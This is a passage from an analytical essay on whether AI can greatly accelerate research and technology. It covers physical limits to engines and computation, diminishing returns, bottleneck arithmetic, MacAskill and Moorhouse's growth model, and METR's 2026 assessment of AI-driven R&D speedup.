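Engines support the sceptic very well. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 0.5% of the heat from its coal into useful work, so the best power stations are seven doublings better. The most that any heat engine can achieve is

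1 − (temperature of its surroundings ÷ temperature of its heat source)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For gas at 1,600°C and surroundings at 15°C, this gives 85%. Hotter gas would raise the limit, but nothing can raise it above 100%, so less than one doubling remains.

Message speed has even less room to improve, relative to past gains. In the early 1860s a letter took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship. A signal through a modern cable takes about 0.03 seconds, which is roughly 30 million times faster. Light in a vacuum would take 0.019 seconds, so engineers can save only about another hundredth of a second.

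Airliners, by contrast, could go about 30 times faster before reaching a physical limit. At roughly 28,000 km/h, a vehicle near the ground would be fast enough to orbit the Earth, and above that speed it would have to push itself downwards to avoid flying off into space. At 28,000 km/h, the longest possible journey would take about 45 minutes instead of 22 hours, but the obstacle is cost, as with the airspeed record.

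Solar cells show why being close to one limit may not matter much. The efficiency of silicon cells has risen less than fivefold since the first practical one, in 1954, which turned 6% of sunlight into electricity. But MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. Most of that drop came from cheaper manufacturing, and the efficiency limit doesn't show how much cheaper panels could get.

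In medicine, some of the largest gains are over, but nobody has found a limit. American life expectancy was 45 in 1870, according to Gordon. Roughly one baby in six died before its first birthday then, compared with about one in 180 now. Preventing all the remaining infant deaths would add less than half a year to life expectancy. Further large gains will have to come mostly from keeping older people alive, which has proved harder. The longest human life on record, 122 years, ended in 1997. But bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so no general law of biology prevents a mammal from living that long.

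Mathematics has no known limit, since there is no last theorem. Chemists estimate that about 10⁶⁰ small molecules could in principle serve as drugs, and they have made only a tiny fraction of them. Nobody can therefore say what percentage of the possible progress in these fields people have made. Progress could still slow, because the remaining theorems may be less interesting and most of the molecules may be useless.

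Mathematicians have proved limits on how efficient software can be at a few tasks. One is sorting a list by comparing items in pairs. Bubble sort, a simple method, can take 500 billion comparisons to sort a million names. Merge sort, a better one, takes about 18.7 million, and any method that works by comparing pairs needs at least about 18.5 million on average. Nobody has proved a similar limit for most software, including the methods that train AI.

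### The limits to computing

Since computing matters most for AI, its limits deserve a closer look. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd worked out how fast a computer weighing one kilogram could possibly run. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a law of quantum mechanics that a system needs a minimum time to change from one distinct state to another, and that this time is shorter for a system with more energy. The most operations per second that a computer with energy E can perform is

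2E ÷ (πħ)

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, a tiny number that sets the scale of quantum effects. Turning the whole kilogram into energy gives a maximum of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Lloyd estimated that an ordinary computer of the time performed 10¹⁰ operations per second, 40 factors of ten below the physical limit. He calculated that computers would reach that limit in about 250 years if their speed doubled every two years, but he thought it highly unlikely that the doubling would continue for so long. A computer at the limit would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and removing its errors would take about as much power as the sun gives off. For computers made of ordinary matter, Lloyd put the limit at about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which is still 30 factors of ten above the computers of the time.

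In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculated a limit on the total computation any civilisation can ever do, however large its computers. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, distant galaxies eventually move out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. They found that this is enough to process about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and concluded that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years. This is easy to check, since a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 18 months passes 10¹²⁰ after just under 600 years.

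Engineers will run into other obstacles long before they reach these limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, tries to identify more relevant limits. It measures progress by "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

For chips, Forethought uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. One joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation of the kind AI uses erases roughly ten bits, which gives the table's limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips are about three million times less efficient than that. However, Forethought cites an estimate that current chip designs have only a 200-fold improvement left, so most of the remaining room requires a new kind of chip. (Computers that never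 erase anything might be able to go past Landauer's limit altogether.)

Forethought thinks that building more chips, powered by energy captured on Earth, could increase effective compute by another factor of 100,000. Its estimate for software, a factor of about a trillion, is the largest and least certain. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up. Forethought guessed that OpenAI would need 10²⁹ operations to train GPT-6, which suggested that software could become 100,000 times more efficient before matching the brain. The brain is probably not the best possible learner, so Forethought multiplied this by between ten thousand and ten billion to allow for further improvements. No law of physics supports that range, and the comparison with the brain assumes that an operation in a computer is as useful as one in a brain.

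A trillionfold increase in effective compute also wouldn't make AI a trillion times more capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute rose between 100,000-fold and a millionfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a trillionfold increase would equal two or slightly more such jumps. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites a study of tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only roughly linearly.

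*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that AI will reach its ceiling much sooner, at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. On this view, AI has already learned from much of what people have written, and new knowledge requires slow experiments. AI could teach itself chess and Go only because a computer can simulate those games perfectly. This argument is good for biology and psychology but weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. One reader agreed that AI would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability, because computers run much faster than neurons and the birth canal doesn't limit their size as it does the human brain's.

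### What a ceiling does to a speedup

Suppose 300 years of progress at today's pace remain before technology reaches its ceiling. If AI made progress a hundred times faster, technology would reach that ceiling in three years. The ceiling limits how long the speedup can last, but it doesn't prevent the speedup. AI 2027 describes 50 to 70 years of progress happening in two years. A ceiling would rule that out only if less than about 50 years of progress remained.

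A ceiling can also make each discovery harder as technology approaches it. In the logistic formula, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. Adding research effort gives

growth rate = r × effort × remaining share of the ceiling

where r is the growth rate far below the ceiling and effort is 1 for the original amount of research. The next table gives the pace as a multiple of r.

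| Share of ceiling reached | Pace with the original effort | Pace with ten times the effort | Improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 9.9 | 100-fold |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | twofold |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 11% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1% |

At 90% of the ceiling, ten times the effort only restores the original pace. If r is 2% a year, technology then reaches 95% of the ceiling in less than four years, and the pace falls to half the original. This supports a much stronger objection, that even an enormous increase in research effort might produce no noticeable speedup. But the objection applies only to technologies that are already near their ceilings. It is a good reason not to expect AI to transform electric motors. Computation per joule is at less than a millionth of its known limit, so the formula predicts almost no loss of pace there.

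However, research can get harder even when technology is far from its limits, and Thorstad bases his argument on this. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first catches are easy, but the fish that remain live deeper and are harder to fool. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the discoveries that remain, regardless of who is looking for them.

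Falling research productivity is a poor guide to how close a technology is to its limit, as computer chips show. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips. If the shrinking gap between chip density and its limit had caused all of that fall, chips would have been at about 94% of the limit by 2014, with only 6% left to gain. Manufacturers have since made chips several times denser, so most of the fall must have had another cause.

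Thorstad accepts that new ideas getting harder to find may not be much of an obstacle to going a little beyond current knowledge. But he thinks it matters a great deal for the claim that AI will improve itself by many factors of ten, because even a small loss at each step adds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade. They calculate that this would require research effort to grow 600-fold over the decade, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, which yields a little over 300 years of progress. So a large enough increase in effort would bring a large speedup even with steeply falling returns.

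### Will new fields keep opening?

The table of physical limits includes only things people already know how to measure. Someone who made such a table in 1800 might have listed candles, sailing ships and horses, and correctly concluded that horses wouldn't get much faster, but the table would have had no row for computation or antibiotics. A new field starts far below its own limit, however close older fields are to theirs, so overall progress could continue even if every row in today's table reached its limit.

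But this reply is itself an extrapolation from the past. New fields have kept opening so far, but that doesn't guarantee they always will. Some kinds of discovery have already ended. Explorers first sighted Antarctica in 1820, and nobody will find another continent. Chemists have filled the gaps in the periodic table, and the new elements they make now decay almost at once.

Vinding discusses this dispute in an appendix, where he admits that predictions of limits to growth have often failed because inventors found ways around expected shortages of food or raw materials. He considers the laws of physics a much safer basis for prediction, though he doesn't rule out surprises, such as a new source of energy. His argument is hard to dispute for the next few thousand years, but nobody can work out from the laws of physics how many useful fields remain to be discovered before then.

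Thorstad argues more modestly that people may find ways around a physical limit, but that growth will probably slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards. The record is mixed. Growth in airspeed slowed before jets arrived, but computing kept getting cheaper as one technology replaced another.

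## Whether AI supplies what caused earlier speedups

If most fields still have room to improve, research could speed up again, but only if something causes it to. Alexander's third premise is that the causes of the earlier speedups can operate again through AI. A cause that mattered in 1800 supports his argument only if AI strengthens it.

### What sped research up before

Most accounts of the earlier rises mention the same few causes, and AI would strengthen some of them much more than others.

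| Cause | How it sped up progress | What AI would add |
|---|---|---|
| More people | More inventors, and more hands to build and test things | Inventors, but hands only with robots |
| Writing and printing | People lost fewer discoveries and could learn from strangers | Some more of the same, since what one AI learns can pass to every copy |
| Energy from coal and oil | Machines replaced muscles, and richer societies could afford more research | Nothing directly, and AI uses a lot of electricity |
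| Instruments | Telescopes and microscopes showed people things they couldn't have worked out by thinking | Better designs and faster analysis, but someone still has to build them |
| Institutions | Universities, journals, patents and companies rewarded research and spread the results | Unclear, since AIs can use existing institutions but also have to wait for them |

Alexander relies on the first cause, through the loop between people and ideas. So do MacAskill and Moorhouse, who write that the supply of skilled researchers has historically driven and limited technological progress. They cite a study which found that after Jewish scientists fled Nazi Germany for the United States, invention there increased in those scientists' fields. But they also cite a study which found that after Soviet mathematicians emigrated in the 1990s, American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects published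 less, probably because the number of jobs hadn't grown.

Population growth also brought much more than thinkers. The extra people dug coal, ground lenses, ran workshops and had accidents that others learned from. An AI in a data centre can only think, at least until it has robots. Patel asked his guests for a case from history in which one input grew very fast, the others didn't, and output still grew rapidly. Kokotajlo suggested the industrial revolution, when the number of machines began to grow much faster than the number of people. He said he was improvising, and the example also supports the opposite view. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machines still needed people to work with them, so the shortage of people eventually limited what more machines could produce.

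Computers are a closer parallel to AI. They have made arithmetic billions of times cheaper than when clerks did it by hand, and arithmetic used to take up a lot of scientists' time. Yet American productivity grows more slowly now than in the 1930s. One likely reason is that scientists still had to do the rest of their work themselves.

### How to get a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is different because it could do nearly all of the thinking in research. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year. For AI, they multiply two trends. The first is the falling cost of running a model. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and a better model cost about $0.04 by early 2025. They treat this 500-fold drop as roughly tenfold a year. The second is the growth in computing power available for running AIs, about 2.5-fold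 a year. If, after a year, each AI needs a tenth as much computing power and 2.5 times as much is available, companies can run 25 times as many AIs.

A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth in human effort. This is the basis for the claim that AI's mental labour is growing "more than 500x faster" than people's. The ratio is smaller when measured by doubling times. AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times faster.

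Their argument doesn't depend on the choice of ratio, because anything that grows 25-fold a year soon goes from negligible to dominant. If AIs did 1% as much research as people this year, they would do a quarter as much next year and six times as much the year after.

However, the AI growth rate includes better software and more computing power, while the human growth rate leaves out the better computers and software that researchers also get each year. Correcting this alone wouldn't change much. If better tools made every researcher 10% more productive each year, human effort would grow by about 14% a year, and AI would still overtake it almost as soon.

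More importantly, the AI figure counts copies. If an AI can't do a piece of research, 25 copies of it usually can't either. The growth rate therefore matters only once AIs can do most of what researchers do, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's evidence that they soon will be able to comes largely from benchmarks. The trends also depend on each other. Companies buy more computers partly because the software keeps improving, so if software stalled, spending on computers would probably slow too.

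MacAskill and Moorhouse do allow for research getting harder. Their formula is

growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. The power of 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so that a hundred times as many researchers get about 32 times as much done. The power of 2.4 means that each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate to about a fifth unless effort rises.

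At present, by this formula, 4% more effort each year keeps technology growing at 1.25% a year. To make that ten times faster at once, effort has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. To keep up the pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The product is about 620, which is the source of their 600-fold figure for a century in a decade. (It has nothing to do with the other 600.)

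### A cure for cancer in the 1960s

So far the calculation assumes that research consists of thinking. Patel doubted this, and asked his guests to imagine a million superintelligences in the 1960s told to cure cancer. If the cure depends on simulating a whole cell, as some biomedical researchers hope, the AIs would first have to invent modern chips, build factories to make them, and then go through 40 years of factory improvements, since each generation of chips built on the one before.

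Alexander replied that there may be several ways to cure cancer, and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. His examples of surprising speed were China's growth after Deng Xiaoping came to power and SpaceX's rockets. Patel thought both examples supported his own view. China could copy Western technology, but AIs would have nobody to copy from. SpaceX needed two decades of experiments, many of them failures, in a field that was already decades old.

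Patel then imagined the Roman emperor Constantine deciding to have an industrial revolution, and somehow knowing that this required machines. It is hard to say what he should do next. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and compared superintelligences to modern people sent back to Rome, who would know roughly where technology was heading but not how to build any of it. The industrial revolution took about 2,000 years to arrive without such help, he said, so getting there in 200 years would be a tenfold speedup and in 20 years a hundredfold one. He didn't know whether either was possible. (Counting from Constantine's reign, the wait was nearer 1,450 years, so a hundredfold speedup would leave the Romans about 15.)

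James Watt's steam engine shows why 15 years might be too few. Watt patented his main improvement in 1769, but he also needed a large cylinder that fitted its piston closely, and nobody could make one accurately enough until 1774, when John Wilkinson solved the problem with a machine for boring cannon. A cleverer Watt might have thought of the machine himself, but he would still have needed to build it, and in ancient Rome he would have needed to improve the iron first.

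Patel also argued that inventors mostly make discoveries by accident. Engineers built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, and deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had to wait for chips developed for video games. Kokotajlo thought these cases were cherry-picked. He argued that if discovery depended mostly on luck, the companies that ran the most experiments would win, but small AI companies with better researchers have repeatedly beaten large ones. He also expects a superintelligence to learn more from each experiment than any person could.

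Kokotajlo and Patel turned out to disagree less than it seemed. Kokotajlo asked how long an army of superintelligences, starting in 2028, would need to build a robot economy that could keep running without people. Patel guessed a little over ten years, until about 2040. The AI 2027 team estimates about one year, based partly on the Second World War, when American car makers took about three years to go from the first plans to producing a bomber an hour. The team assumes that superintelligences could convert factories three times faster. That is a guess, but even Patel's timeline would be astonishingly fast by the standards of any earlier century.

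### Speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world limits how fast AI can improve at practical work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their comparison between self-driving cars and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which a better system collects better data. AlphaZero took a few hours, but the cars took over two decades because a bad driver can kill people, so each version could take on only slightly harder roads than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on discoveries about people, from drug tests to economic policy, because societies won't let AIs experiment freely on them.

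The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It thinks self-driving cars took a long time to develop because current AI needs far more data than people do, and it sees no reason to think future AI will. This is a good answer for driving, where the skill already exists and the AI only has to learn it, although a teenager has also had sixteen years to learn how people and objects move. The answer works less well for medicine, because a trial that has to show that more patients are alive after five years will take at least five years, however quickly the AI learns.

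The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users determine how fast people adopt AI. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy an approved system. The survey shows how fast AI advice can spread, but it is weaker evidence of how fast new drugs can, because doctors normally can't prescribe them until a regulator approves them.

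In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Narayanan tells the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra that he would count it against his view if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if someone built truly convincing simulations. He also agrees that he would change his views substantially if AI companies were letting their AIs lead teams and move large sums of money.

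### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which five are thinking and five are waiting for experiments. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would take five years, so the pace would only double. In general, if a share f of the time can't be shortened and the rest goes s times faster,

speedup = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

| Share of time that can't be shortened | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
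|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A century of progress can therefore happen in a decade only if at most 10% of the time is impossible to shorten, and in a year only if at most 1% is. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly reasons that faster coding can raise programmers' output only up to a fixed limit if the rest of their job is a strict bottleneck.

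The formula describes a chain of steps that each have to wait for the one before, as in Patel's story about chips. Many research projects don't depend on each other in this way. A drug trial may take five years, but if companies ran ten times as many trials at once, they would get ten times as many results per year after a five-year delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point, saying that fixed delays would postpone a century of progress in a decade but not prevent it. But running ten times as many trials would take ten times as many patients and clinics, which more thinking doesn't supply.

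Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if AI labour were abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most useful experiments. AIs could also look for discoveries in old data and replace some experiments with simulations. So the share of time that can't be shortened could fall, although nobody knows how far.

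To allow for physical inputs, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that labour makes up about 70% of the cost of research, and they replace S in their formula with

thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3

With no extra equipment, a thousandfold increase in thinking then raises research effort 126-fold, and the 620-fold rise in effort requires nearly 10,000 times as much thinking. Their conservative scenario provides a ten-million-fold increase. But this version assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing laboratories, which Patel disputes.

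In a footnote they try a harsher version, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which growth starts at 1.5% a year and each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-million-fold increase is seven tenfold increases, which brings growth to 19.6%, or 13 times the starting rate. That is still above ten times, but this version leaves out the problem of ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" when it is included. So the forecast depends heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments, and history is little guide to that because thinkers and laboratories have usually grown in number together.

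MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields don't hold back the average. Suppose mathematics and computing make up a tenth of research and go 100 times faster, while everything else stays the same. The average pace is then 10.9 times the old one, enough for a century of progress in a decade. But if every new technology needs some of each kind of research, and the slow kinds take up nine tenths of the time, the pace rises by only 11%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since some mathematics is useful as soon as someone proves it, while a better theory of cancer doesn't help patients until someone makes a drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse also caution that a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. For example, people spend little on lighting now that it is cheap.

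### What AI had done by late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best measurement so far, a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic, but it covers only well-specified tasks. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the speedup. If AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times what it was before.

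The estimate depends on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Infobae adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

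Still, the result surprised people who follow the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Soon after AI 2027 came out, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that AI research was too messy and too limited by computing power for AI to speed it up dramatically, and predicted that progress would continue without "an obvious acceleration". That prediction seems to have been wrong, at least at Anthropic.

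But bottlenecks may partly explain why the company sped up so much less than its staff thought. If the 12-fold gain they reported held wherever AI helped, and the company went twice as fast, the bottleneck formula implies that AI left about 45% of the work no faster than before. This is only a rough illustration, because diminishing returns could also explain the gap, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer evidence that later tools do save programmers time, though the trials have become less reliable.

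METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation. It also found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and noted its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself. By that account, Anthropic hadn't yet given its AIs the kind of authority that would change Narayanan's mind.

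In mathematics, AI was already working with much less help. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus.

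These results show that AI can supply a kind of research effort that only people used to provide, which is what Alexander's third premise requires. They aren't enough to calculate a progress multiplier, because nobody knows how long mathematicians would have taken to solve the same problems or how important most of those problems are.

### Why mathematics and software are unusual

OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and by the next day there was a version that a computer could check. A chemist who thought of a promising drug that day would usually need most of a decade to get it through trials and approval. Software is closer to mathematics than to drug development, because a programmer can often test a new version within minutes. AI research needs experiments, and large ones are slow and expensive, but they run on computers that the company already controls.

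Fast checking also makes it easier to train AIs for these fields. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or high-energy particle physics.

Biology has one success on a comparable scale. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to do what it did in one. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out during about half a century. Many other questions in biology have no such data, and AI progress on them would have to wait for people or robots to do the experiments.
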